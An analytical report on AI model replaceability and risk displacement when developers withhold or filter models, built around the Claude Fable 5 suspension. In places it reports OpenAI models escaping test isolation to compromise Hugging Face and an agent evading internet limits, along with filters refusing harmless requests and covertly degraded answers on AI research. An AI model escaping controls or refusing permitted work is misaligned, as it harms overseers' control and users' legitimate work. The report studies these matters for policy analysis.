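A rough correction is to calculate each model's share of all the pull requests the Fable users opened, labelled or not. Those naming Fable 5 fell by about 13.5 percentage points, from 13.6% of the total to almost zero. Those naming Opus 4.8 rose from somewhere between zero and 3% before the suspension to 5% during it. Opus 4.8's visible gain was therefore between 2 and 5 points, which gives a diversion ratio of only about 15% to 37%.

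The true ratio could be much higher, because some of the unlabelled work probably came from Opus 4.8 too. Hua thinks developers labelled their work unusually often during Fable 5's first days. The labels cannot show how many users Anthropic kept. To find that out, a reviewer would need account records from Anthropic and its competitors, or a survey of the affected users.

#### What new releases reveal

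Withdrawals are rare, so analysts more often infer how users switch between models from what happens when a new one is released. Fradkin did this with OpenRouter, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet displaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to expand the market.

A third release that Fradkin studied, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, also gained users quickly without an obvious fall in the use of other models. If that use was new, some people had found no existing model good enough or cheap enough, and withholding Gemini 2.5 Pro would have deprived them of benefits that no rival was supplying. This evidence is weak because the early version was free and had request limits, so demand for the paid version might have been different.

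Market expansion on OpenRouter is also easy to overestimate. Total traffic there grew from about 50 billion to more than 250 billion tokens a day between January and April 2025, so a rival could lose customers to a new model while its total use still rose because other customers were arriving. OpenRouter's records also leave out ChatGPT's own app, so a person who had used that app and then tried Gemini through OpenRouter would appear to be a new user.

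Even if all the growth is real, the new users might not lose much if the model were withdrawn. Some may have started only because it was free, and might value it very little. An analyst should treat market expansion as a sign that s, the share of users able to switch, is below 1, and estimate separately how much the new users value the model.

Fradkin's data also give a reason to be cautious about predicting diversion from prices and benchmark scores. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens and scored 60.4% on a programming benchmark without extended reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Many customers still preferred Claude, and it remained the most popular model in two leading programming apps. Its users may have valued something the benchmark did not measure, or their tools may have worked better with Claude. If Anthropic had withdrawn the model, an analyst relying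 on these figures might have predicted that users would lose nothing, because Gemini was cheaper and scored higher.

### Why the developer's revenue gives a different answer

Users' losses are hard to estimate from the developer's accounts, for instance from a slowdown in Anthropic's revenue growth in June. A Fable user who switched to Opus 4.8 was still Anthropic's customer, so if that user's work took longer, the loss would not appear in the company's revenue. If the user moved to a competitor, Anthropic's income would fall, but much of that would be a transfer between companies.

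The two losses can move in opposite directions. Suppose 1,000 customers each pay $100 a month for a model that is worth $300 to them before subtracting the price. The developer's older model costs the same and is worth $280, and a rival's model is worth $285. Fifty customers stop using AI for the job whatever happens.

| Response to the withdrawal | Stay with the older model | Move to the rival | Developer's lost revenue | Value users lose |
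|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few customers leave | 750 | 200 | $25,000 | $33,000 |
| Many customers leave | 450 | 500 | $55,000 | $31,500 |

When 300 more customers leave for the rival, the developer's lost revenue more than doubles, but users lose slightly less because they end up with a better substitute. In both cases, almost half of the users' loss falls on the 50 people who stop.

Slower growth could also come from people who postponed signing up until Fable 5 returned. Anthropic would receive some of their money a few weeks late, but they might have used another model in the meantime. These groups cannot be separated using monthly revenue, which also includes customers who never used Fable 5.

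### The filter added when Fable 5 returned

One of the losses from the suspension continued after it ended, because Fable 5 returned with a new filter that flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The government had acted after Amazon researchers found a way to make the model identify weaknesses in software despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained the filter before bringing the model back, and says it blocks this technique in more than 99% of cases. When the filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8.

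The filters had blocked harmless requests even before the suspension, because Anthropic had deliberately set the original ones to stop many requests that were probably safe. Fortune (2026) quoted its warning to users that they might see more false positives while it refined the filters. Some AI researchers objected to a different restriction. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that the model gave worse answers to questions about how to build powerful AI models. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called this restriction "appalling" and objected that Anthropic had imposed it in an underhand way. His complaint matters for replaceability because people who do not know they are getting a worse answer have no reason to ask another model.

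Anthropic's announcement does not give the share of harmless requests that the new filter blocks. After Fable 5 returned, users reported that it refused basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before. These reports show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Search Engine Journal interpreted Anthropic's warning about coding requests as a sign that the company might not be fully satisfied with the filter.

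The one available figure for the original filters comes from Hua, who reports that Opus 4.8 took over about a fifth of the runs meant for Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of difficult computer tasks, because of safety refusals. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by only 1.6 points on that benchmark, compared with 10.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, and Hua attributes the small lead largely to these refusals. Everyday requests are easier and probably trigger the filters less often. Still, the result shows that a filter can remove much of a model's advantage while the model remains officially available.

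Sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8 keeps the loss small because users get a substitute immediately, without opening an account elsewhere. Suppose Fable 5 provides £10 of value per request and Opus 4.8 provides £9. If the filter reroutes 5% of harmless requests, users lose an average of 5 pence per request, compared with £1 during a full withdrawal. If the rerouted requests are typical, users would lose as much in 20 months of filtering as in one month of withdrawal. They would lose that much sooner if the filter mostly rerouted the difficult debugging jobs for which people chose Fable 5.

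The filter also makes it harder to interpret what users did after the suspension. Fable 5's share of their labelled pull requests fell from 82.3% before the suspension to 26.9% in the first two weeks of July. Most users may have found Opus 4.8 good enough, but the drop could also have other causes. Anthropic initially let subscribers use only half of their weekly limit on Fable 5 and planned to charge extra for the model from 8 July, though it later postponed the charge until after 12 July. Anthropic had also released Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June, which gave users another option.

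The drop also looks larger than it was because about a third of the labelled pull requests in those two weeks did not name a particular Claude model. Most of these came from one developer. Among the pull requests that did name a model, Fable 5's share was about 41%. Many users had a reason to return to Fable 5 even with the new restrictions, while others may have stayed away because of the price, the limits or the filter. The fall in use alone therefore cannot show how well Opus 4.8 had replaced Fable 5.

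## Identifying losses that substitutes do not cover

Most programmers who lost Claude Fable 5 could carry on with Opus 4.8. But some users of a withheld model will be worse off, because no other model can do the job, the substitute would arrive too late, its supplier doesn't have the capacity to serve them, or their employer doesn't allow them to use it. An assessor should look for these users before applying an average estimate of replaceability to everyone.

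### Tasks only one model can do

Research mathematics provides a clear example. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website about the problems Paul Erdős posed, chose 68 that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered important and difficult. Epoch AI turned them into a benchmark. A model gets one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check the reasoning.

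According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, one for $218 and the other for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. A mathematician who needed one of those two results in September apparently had no substitute at that price.

Astra solved both problems reliably. It succeeded in all 6 attempts at one and all 4 at the other, including Epoch's further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. The other models' failures are less conclusive, because each had only one try. A model that can solve a problem half the time could easily fail once, so an assessor should give the other models several tries.

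Results also depend on the budget. In the extra attempts, Astra solved three more problems, but the cheapest solution to each cost between $363 and $617. A rival that fails with $300 might succeed with $3,000. If it did, users would pay more but still get the proof. Some failures may also come from the requirement to use Lean. When an OpenAI model solved an earlier Erdős problem, its proof took 18 pages in ordinary language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A mathematician who can check a written argument might still get useful ideas from a model that scores zero.

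Existing models can sometimes produce a result once people know to ask for it. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk's observation that Sol and Fable had since proved the existence of nonsofic groups, a type of algebraic structure, in their ordinary chat interfaces. But Astra's success had already shown which problems were worth trying. If OpenAI had kept both the model and its results secret, people might have spent their money on problems that no model could solve.

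A developer can also publish results without releasing the model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October 2026, many of them from the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. The Next Web reported that an unreleased OpenAI model wrote those proofs. Mathematicians can use a published proof without access to the model, so an assessor should subtract the value of the developer's published results from the users' loss.

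A model that leads in one field may not lead in others. In Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Astra has a record score of 170 on an index of mathematical ability, but its software engineering score of 164 is lower than Fable 5.1's 167. By this measure, if OpenAI had delayed Astra, programmers would still have had a better model in Fable 5.1.

A withheld model probably has no substitute for a task if it succeeds repeatedly while every rival scores close to zero, even with several attempts and a generous budget. The loss can still be small. For example, a three-month delay in getting a proof only defers the benefit if the proof is worth just as much three months later.

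### Benefits that depend on timing

Even a perfect substitute is of little use if it arrives after the user needed it. For example, the owner of a program has to fix a flaw before attackers find it. Attackers already use AI. CyberScoop describes an Anthropic report on misuse of its models up to August 2026, including a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations.

Suppose a withheld model would immediately find 200 serious flaws. Attackers have a 5% chance of finding each one in any month, and every flaw they find first causes £100,000 of damage. The share they find within n months is:

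share found = 1 − 0.95^n

With no substitute, attackers would find about 28.5 of the flaws during a three-month delay and cause £2.85 million of damage. If an equally good substitute arrived after two months, they would find 19.5 and cause £1.95 million. Replaceability is only 0.32, even though the substitute finds every flaw that the withheld model would have found. (Releasing the model might also help attackers, which belongs in the calculation of risk.)

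Giving the model to the people who maintain the affected software would avoid much of this loss.

An assessor can recognise such a benefit when the user names an outside event that would end its value, such as an attack, the closing date of a tender or the start of the flu season. The assessor can also ask what the user would pay for the same result on the last day of the delay. A mathematician might pay almost the full price for a proof, but once attackers had stolen a company's data, the company would pay much less to learn how they got in.

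### Competitors without spare capacity

A competitor may not have enough specialised chips to serve everyone who wants to switch. Suppose users could get 90% of a withheld model's value from a competitor's model and 80% from the developer's older one. If the competitor can serve only 30% of them and the rest use the older model, replaceability is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.83, before switching costs. If the older model is unavailable too, replaceability falls to 0.27.

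Computing capacity matters most when a whole service disappears. A developer that only delays a new model can usually serve its older model on the chips it had set aside for the launch, unless it uses those chips for training instead.

A competitor that is already at capacity may also limit its existing customers' use to make room for new ones. A society-wide account should include what those customers lose, even though they never intended to use the withheld model.

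The shortage may be greater in some countries than in others. American export controls have left China with a large and growing deficit in computing power, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS. Kyle Chan explains in written testimony to a US House committee that Chinese developers have had to focus on efficiency, for instance by storing a model's parameters at lower precision so that it needs less computing. But users of Chinese open-weight models don't have to rely on Chinese chips. CNAS notes that large American cloud companies also run models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot.

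The signs of a shortage at the competitor are waiting lists, slow responses, strict usage limits and price rises. A notice accompanying Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) announced higher usage limits for Claude together with a deal for more computing from SpaceX. This suggests that a lack of capacity had kept the old limits down.

### Users tied to one supplier

Some customers can't move to a competitor even if it has spare capacity. A contract may commit them to one developer, their security staff may have approved only that developer, or their software may not work with anyone else's models.

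Suppose a bank would get £100,000 of value a month from a withheld model, £95,000 from a rival's model and £60,000 from the developer's older one. If the bank could switch to the rival's model immediately, a three-month delay in release would cost it £15,000. If its security team took two months to approve the rival's model and the bank used the older one in the meantime, it would lose £40,000 in each of those months and £5,000 in the third, a total of £85,000.

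Security teams have good reasons to be careful. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of forwarding some of their customers' requests, which contained internal code and working login credentials, to Claude without those customers' knowledge.

Other arrangements make switching easier. Software that uses OpenRouter can change to another company's model through the same connection. Cloud companies also sell models from several developers, and CNAS quotes Amazon's guarantee that it does not share customers' inputs or the models' outputs with those developers. A business that has already approved Amazon's service may be able to change models there without approving a new supplier.

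A customer's own records are the best evidence that it is tied to one supplier. An assessor can check the list of approved suppliers, how long the last approval took, the penalty for leaving the contract and whether the customer's software already works with a second company's models. A customer who already uses two suppliers isn't tied to either. Penalty payments are a transfer, but they can still stop a customer from switching.

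### When followers depend on the leader

The calculations so far assume that competitors' models would arrive on the same dates whether or not the leader released its own. A developer can object that its release is one reason they arrive so soon. A release shows competitors what is possible, pressures them to respond and gives them outputs to train on. Published lags come from a period when leaders usually released their models, so they may understate how long users would wait if a leader held back.

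#### Evidence of copying

Most of the evidence is about distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

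By September, Anthropic had identified further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. All these campaigns targeted generally available models, and Anthropic saw no attempts against its restricted-access models, Mythos Preview and its successor Mythos 5. This supports the developer's objection, since followers cannot easily train on the outputs of a model they cannot use.

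The NSA, CISA and FBI go further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say it significantly shortens development. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a claim that the American company Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. If so, delaying a Chinese model could also slow an American competitor.

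Sometimes the apparent substitute was the leader's own model. According to Anthropic, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. A user who switched from Claude to Kimi might therefore still have been using Claude. If Anthropic had withdrawn the Claude model behind those answers, the substitute would have failed or got worse the same day.

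#### How much copying helps

These campaigns show that followers wanted the leader's outputs, but not how much longer followers would have taken without them. Small experiments show that distillation can work very well on some tasks. *The Distillation Game* (2026) reports results for Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, after training on worked solutions from three commercial models. The model solved 52% to 55% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, compared with 3% after training on questions and final answers alone. On the harder MATH benchmark, the worked solutions raised its score only from 11% to between 12% and 16%.

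How much a model gains from a teacher model also depends on the teacher's quality. In *TraceForge* (2026), models that learned from Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6.1 Sol did far better than one that learned from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. A follower may therefore gain more from the leader's newest model than from the models that remain available during a delay.

Nathan Lambert is more sceptical in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. He thinks distillation can help a follower catch up much faster in particular areas, but he does not consider it crucial to the Chinese developers' later-stage training. Using another model's outputs well is a research problem, and some teacher models unexpectedly make their student models worse. The best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems, which another model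 cannot supply. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a member of the AI company Zyphra, similarly describes copied data as mostly a starting point and attributes the major gains to reinforcement learning.

CNAS partly answers this argument. A follower can use the leader's model to grade its own model's attempts, which is valuable when the attempts are hard to grade, such as translations of a whole program into another language. Copying may therefore help with reinforcement learning too. But CNAS concedes that nobody can measure the total effect directly. Researchers would have to train the same Chinese model once with and once without the copied data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data they cannot get.

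Trends in benchmark scores don't settle the question either. SCSP, another American think tank, estimates in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* that the Chinese frontier trailed the American one on Epoch's index by about 26 points in September 2023, 3 in January 2025 and 9 in November 2025. It warns that benchmark data cannot separate the effect of copying from Chinese engineers' own progress.

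Changes in access may provide better evidence. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates that new defences have reduced the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If followers now take longer to match Claude than before, they probably relied on it, although a worsening chip shortage could have the same effect. An independent body should make this comparison, because Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

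Large rivals that train their own models in parallel probably depend less on the leader. OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, too soon to have built it in response, though the announcement may have affected the release date. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, copying innovations and training on a rival's outputs mainly help a developer with less computing power catch up. To overtake the leader, it would have to improve its algorithms and data faster than the leader does.

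#### Adding dependence to the calculation

An assessor can represent this dependence with a number, c, from 0 to 1. It is the fraction of the leader's delay that carries over to the substitute. If the substitute would arrive L months after the leader's planned release date, and the leader delays by D months, then:

months until the substitute arrives = L + (c × D)

An earlier hypothetical example had a six-month delay to a model worth £10 million a month. The existing substitute provided £6 million a month, and a rival's new model was due after two months and provided £9 million. Dependence changes the result as follows:

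| Dependence (c) | Rival's model arrives | Forgone benefit | Replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | After 2 months | £12 million | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | After 5 months | £21 million | 0.65 |
| 1 | After 8 months | £24 million | 0.60 |

With complete dependence, the rival's model arrives too late to help during the delay, but the existing substitute still provides 60% of the value. The objection therefore weakens the case for replaceability but does not refute it. Since c is unknown, an assessor should test a separate range of values for each competitor. For a competitor that had finished most of its training before the leader's planned release date, c should be near zero.

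Some losses continue after the delay ends. Suppose a hospital can use only open-weight models, and the next one would be worth an extra £100,000 a month to it. If half of the leader's delay carries over to that model (c = 0.5), a six-month delay makes the hospital wait three months longer. This costs the hospital £300,000, even though it was never going to use the leader's model.

### When several developers hold back

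Competitors' models are useful substitutes only if those competitors don't delay too. Suppose three developers have equally good new models ready, and each developer's users would get £10 million of value a month from its model. If one developer delays, its users can get 90% of that value from the other two models, so they lose £1 million a month. If all three delay, all users have to rely on older models that provide 60% of the value, and together they lose £12 million a month. Each developer could truthfully say that its users would lose only £1 million a month if it delayed alone, but those three losses add up to £3 million, a quarter of the joint loss.

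The order in which developers join also affects what each can claim. Assume that any one of them has enough capacity to serve everybody:

| Developers delaying | Total monthly loss | Loss added by the latest to join |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1 million | £1 million |
| 2 | £2 million | £1 million |
| 3 | £12 million | £10 million |

The last developer could correctly object that its delay would cost users £10 million, far more than either of the other delays. But the loss would be that large only because the other two developers had already delayed. An assessor who judged the developers one at a time might require the first two to adopt the safeguard and excuse the third, even if all three models were equally dangerous.

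Developers can hold back together without an agreement. A regulator might rule on each developer separately, assuming each time that the others would carry on, until its rulings covered the whole industry. Developers might also hold back at about the same time in response to the same kind of incident.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a two-week pause in August 2026 in the reinforcement learning intended to prepare its latest models for deployment. It also reports that the company kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, which describes a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments. In late September, the Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI was again pausing training of its most capable models, after an agent evaded limits on its internet access.

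These pauses did not stop new models from reaching customers. 9to5Mac reported that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra two days later. An assessor estimating users' losses for September could therefore still have counted each company's new model as a substitute for the other's. Substitution is a weaker assumption for the models whose training was interrupted, since both companies may release those later than planned. The assessor should check whether the delays overlap in the months when users would have received those models, which may be long after the pauses.

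An agreed slowdown would make the overlap larger. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to coordinate its pace. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed with the need to pace development, and that Elon Musk, who owns the competing developer xAI, posted "Dario is right". But the specific commitment Altman matched was to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which need not delay a model. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat. It would therefore be premature to assume that every leading developer will hold back, but an assessor should calculate what would happen if some did.

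To assess a group, the assessor should:

- list the developers likely to hold back and the months in which their delays would overlap
- remove all of their withheld models from the list of substitutes
- postpone any followers' models that depend on them
- check whether the remaining suppliers have enough capacity for everyone
- add up all users' losses, counting each user once, and compare the total with the risk that the whole group's safeguards remove

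The last step matters because developers may also reduce risk more when they act together. A large joint loss is therefore not enough reason to reject a joint safeguard.

If the assessor does not know whether other developers will also delay, they can weight each possibility by its probability. In the example with three developers, suppose there is a 30% chance that both of the others will delay and a 70% chance that neither will. One developer's decision to delay would then cost users an expected 0.7 × £1 million + 0.3 × £10 million, or £3.7 million a month, compared with the £1 million it would report if it assumed it would be acting alone.

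## Applying the same comparison to the risk

When a developer holds a model back, people who would have misused it can switch to another one, just as ordinary users can. The substitutes that reduce users' losses may therefore also make the safeguard less effective. An analyst who counts substitutes on only one side of the gross disproportion test will get a biased answer.

Risk displacement, p, is the share of the averted harm that other models or developers cause instead. Suppose a safeguard would avert £5 million of expected harm if nothing replaced the withheld model, but other models then cause £2 million of that harm. Here p is 0.4, and the safeguard averts a net £3 million.

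### The combined ratio

The direct cost, C, is what the developer spends on the safeguard, mainly on staff and computing. It can be large. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. G is the gross benefit, r is replaceability, and R is the harm that the safeguard would avert if nothing replaced the model. Since G × (1 − r) is the forgone benefit, the ratio to compare with the disproportion factor is:

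ratio = (C + G × (1 − r)) ÷ (R × (1 − p))

An analyst who ignored substitutes altogether would use (C + G) ÷ R. Counting them on both sides favours the safeguard if it makes the ratio smaller:

(C + G × (1 − r)) ÷ (R × (1 − p)) < (C + G) ÷ R

If p is less than 1, multiplying both sides by R × (1 − p) and dividing them by C + G gives:

1 − r × G ÷ (C + G) < 1 − p

which is the same as:

r × G ÷ (C + G) > p

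The left side is the share of the sacrifice that substitutes remove, so substitution favours the safeguard when that share is larger than the share of the risk reduction they remove. If the direct cost is negligible, r only has to exceed p. But if a filter costs £9 million to run and withholds £1 million of benefits, a replaceability of 0.8 removes only 8% of the sacrifice, which is less than the 10% of the risk reduction lost to a risk displacement of 0.1.

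The earlier hypothetical three-month delay had an averted harm of £5 million, a gross benefit of £100 million and a replaceability of 0.8. Suppose it also has a direct cost of £5 million. The ratio is 21 if the analyst ignores substitutes and 5 if the analyst counts them only for benefits. Risk displacement raises it again:

| Risk displacement | Harm really averted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £5 million | 5 |
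| 0.25 | £3.75 million | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | £2.5 million | 10 |
| 0.76 | £1.2 million | 21 |
| 0.9 | £0.5 million | 50 |

With a disproportion factor of 10, the developer must delay if p is 0.5 or less. Between 0.5 and 0.76, counting substitutes still lowers the ratio, but not enough to require the delay. The condition shows only whether substitution strengthens or weakens the case for delay, so the analyst still has to calculate the ratio to find out whether the delay is required.

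If p is exactly 1, the safeguard averts nothing and the ratio is undefined. If p is greater than 1, the safeguard raises total risk and the formula gives a negative ratio. A negative ratio is below any disproportion factor, so it could look like a pass in a spreadsheet. An analyst should check that 1 − p is positive before dividing.

Displacement can also be negative. If competitors learn from the leader's releases, delaying a release may also delay competitors' dangerous capabilities. The safeguard would then prevent more harm than the leader's model alone would have caused.

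All of this assumes the society-wide account of sacrifice. On the duty-holder account, the ratio no longer includes G, but displacement could still shrink the risk reduction, so substitution could only help the developer. It is unclear whether a British regulator would accept that. In HSE's example of workshop fumes, the employer itself moves the hazard, whereas a competitor decides for itself to sell a dangerous model.

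### Child seats on aircraft

American airlines let children under two fly free on an adult's lap. A child held this way has less protection in a crash or severe turbulence than one in a safety seat. In August 2005, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, decided not to require safety seats for these children. Parents would have had to buy an extra ticket, and the FAA concluded that some families would drive instead, which is more dangerous.

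Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children Traveling on Commercial Airplanes*, estimated that requiring safety seats could prevent about 0.4 child deaths a year in air crashes, but that extra road deaths would exceed this number if more than about 5% to 10% of affected families switched to driving.

At that point, p is 1. If road deaths rise in proportion to the number of families who switch, p would be between 0.2 and 0.4 if 2% of families switched and between 2 and 4 if 20% did. A small amount of switching can cancel the benefit of a safety measure if the alternative is much more dangerous, so an analyst needs to estimate both how many people will switch and how dangerous the substitute is.

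The FAA's argument depended on predicting what parents would do. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, wanted a requirement and disputed that prediction. A developer who predicts that a safeguard will drive users to a more dangerous model makes the same kind of claim, and should have to support it with evidence that users would switch.

The price of the extra ticket caused the problem, so a cheaper ticket might have solved it. Similarly, AI developers can sometimes make a safeguard less burdensome for users. For example, Anthropic reroutes blocked Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8, which gives users less reason to switch to a competitor with weaker safeguards.

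### Estimating displacement by type of risk

#### Misuse

An attacker needs only one model that is capable enough and poorly protected. If attackers already know of such a model and can use it, stronger protection on other models may do little to stop them.

Displacement is smaller if attackers do not know about that model or cannot easily use it. For a single substitute, a rough estimate is:

p = a × b × h

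Here a is the share of attackers who know that the substitute would help them, and b is the share of that group able to switch. The last term, h, is the harm they cause with the substitute as a fraction of the harm they would have caused with the withheld model. If a is 0.6, b is 0.8 and h is 0.9, then p is 0.43.

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), questions whether a and b are close to 1. A bad actor might choose a famous model over a more capable one, because information about models' dangerous abilities may not be public. Open-weight models can also be hard to set up, since they may need powerful computers and technical skill.

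They also doubt that a second dangerous model would add nothing to the first. Suppose an attacker could cause £3 million of harm with either of two models alone, but £7 million by combining them. Withholding one model averts £4 million of harm, even with the other still available. That is more than the £3 million the attacker could have caused with the withheld model alone, so p is about −0.33.

The value of h depends on the substitute model's safeguards as well as its capability. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was a partial substitute for Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, but its safeguards may have blocked attackers from abilities that ordinary customers could use. A model can therefore replace most of the benefit but much less of the misuse. An open-weight model may replace more of the misuse than the benefit, because attackers can run it without the developer's filters, while some businesses can't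 or won't run it at all.

The value of p also depends on when a substitute arrives. AISI estimates that open-weight models lag leading models by four to seven months in cybersecurity, so attackers might have no equally capable one to switch to during a three-month delay in releasing a leading model. If a poorly protected substitute arrived after two months and restored 90% of the misuse for the remaining month, p for the whole delay would be 0.3.

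Some protection lasts after competitors catch up. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period when AI can give cyber defenders an advantage. If a developer first gives a model only to people who fix software, users of any later model can't exploit the flaws those people repair. If restricted access prevents £5 million of misuse of the developer's own model, and the repairs prevent another £1 million of misuse of competitors' models, then p is −0.2.

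#### Accidents among users

Accidents include harm from false medical advice or from a chatbot that worsens a user's mental illness. Williams and colleagues expect such risks to grow with the number of people exposed to a poorly protected model. Accidents at one company do not make accidents at another less likely, so a rival's bad record is no reason for a developer to expect its own safeguards to be useless.

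How much risk the safeguard displaces depends on whether it makes users leave. A filter that stops dangerous medical advice protects people while they keep using the same model, so p is close to zero. A delay sends people elsewhere, and they can have accidents there:

p = share of users who switch × (accident rate with the substitute ÷ accident rate with the withheld model)

If 80% of users switch to an equally safe model, then p, the accidents caused by substitutes divided by those the withheld model would have caused, is 0.8. If the substitute causes half as many accidents per user, p is 0.4, and if it causes twice as many, p is 1.6. This last case could easily happen if the withheld model makes fewer mistakes than the older one it would have replaced. Delaying the new model might still be right because of the risk of misuse, but the delay would not reduce accidents.

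People who stop using AI can also be harmed. A patient who would have asked the withheld model about a drug might instead follow bad advice from a website or consult a pharmacist. The analyst should compare the model's risks with the risks of what those people would actually do without it, as the FAA did for parents.

Some harms come from the way many AI systems together change a workplace or an institution. Williams and colleagues think these structural risks might also increase with each additional deployment of a poorly protected model.

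#### Training and internal use

A developer can cause harm before it sells a model to anyone. During internal cybersecurity tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI acknowledges that it was running the models with reduced safeguards to test their full abilities, and that nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. California has since sued the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleges that this was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control.

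If OpenAI prevents this kind of harm, a competitor's product does not cause it instead. For example, if OpenAI isolates its test systems properly, the attack on Hugging Face does not happen, and no customer of another company carries it out. For most accidents inside a developer, p should be close to zero.

The replaceable share of the risk, p, may be higher for a catastrophe that can happen only once. Williams and colleagues give the example of two models that each carry a 1% chance of escaping human control. If the chances are independent, the total is 1.99%. A safeguard that eliminates the risk from one model lowers the total to 1%, a reduction of 0.99 percentage points. So p is only 0.01, the chance that the other model would have caused the catastrophe anyway. For p to be large, the other developer must already be very likely to cause the same catastrophe.

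The result changes if the rival becomes more reckless in response. Suppose one developer pauses and the rival, now closer to the lead, raises its own risk from 1% to 1.5%. The pause then reduces the total risk from 1.99% to 1.5%, and p is 0.51. If the rival's risk instead rises to 2.5%, the pause increases the total risk, and p is 1.51. The case for continuing in order to keep a careful developer in front therefore depends on how the particular rival would react, and an analyst needs evidence about that.

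The analyst should also check whether the safeguard reduces internal risk at all. A developer that delays a launch may keep using the model in its own research and use the spare computing capacity for more training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate protections for research, use by employees and release to customers, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The analyst should likewise use separate values of R and p for each stage.

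#### Combining the types

Nobody seems to have measured displacement for an AI model in the way that Hua measured the work lost when Fable 5 disappeared. The following values are starting points based on the reasoning above:

| Risk | Starting value of p | What would raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, with an equally capable and poorly protected model available | 0.5 to 0.9 | Attackers who know the model and can easily run it |
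| Misuse, with only weaker or well-protected models available | 0 to 0.3 | A less protected rival arriving soon |
| Accidents, during a delay | Share of users who switch, if the substitute is equally safe | A substitute that makes more mistakes |
| Accidents, with a filter that keeps users | Near 0 | Users leaving because of wrongly blocked requests |
| Training and internal use | Near 0 | Rivals taking more risks in response |

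The analyst calculates a combined p by weighting each p by the harm it applies to. Suppose the three-month delay also stops internal use, and its £5 million of averted harm consists of £2 million from misuse (p = 0.7), £1 million from accidents (p = 0.6) and £2 million from internal use (p = 0.05). Other models and developers then bring back £2.1 million of that harm, so the combined p is 0.42 and the delay averts £2.9 million. With the earlier sacrifice of £25 million, the ratio is 8.6 and the developer must delay. If the analyst applied the misuse figure of 0.7 to all the harm, the ratio would be 16.7 and the developer would wrongly appear to be excused.

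### Company clauses about competitors

By October 2025, 13 organisations had published safety frameworks for frontier AI. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these explicitly or implicitly compared the company's risks with those of its competitors' models.

| Company | Comparison in its framework as of October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without equivalent ones |
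| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust security if its model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | Treats a risk as critical only if the threat would not occur without its particular model |
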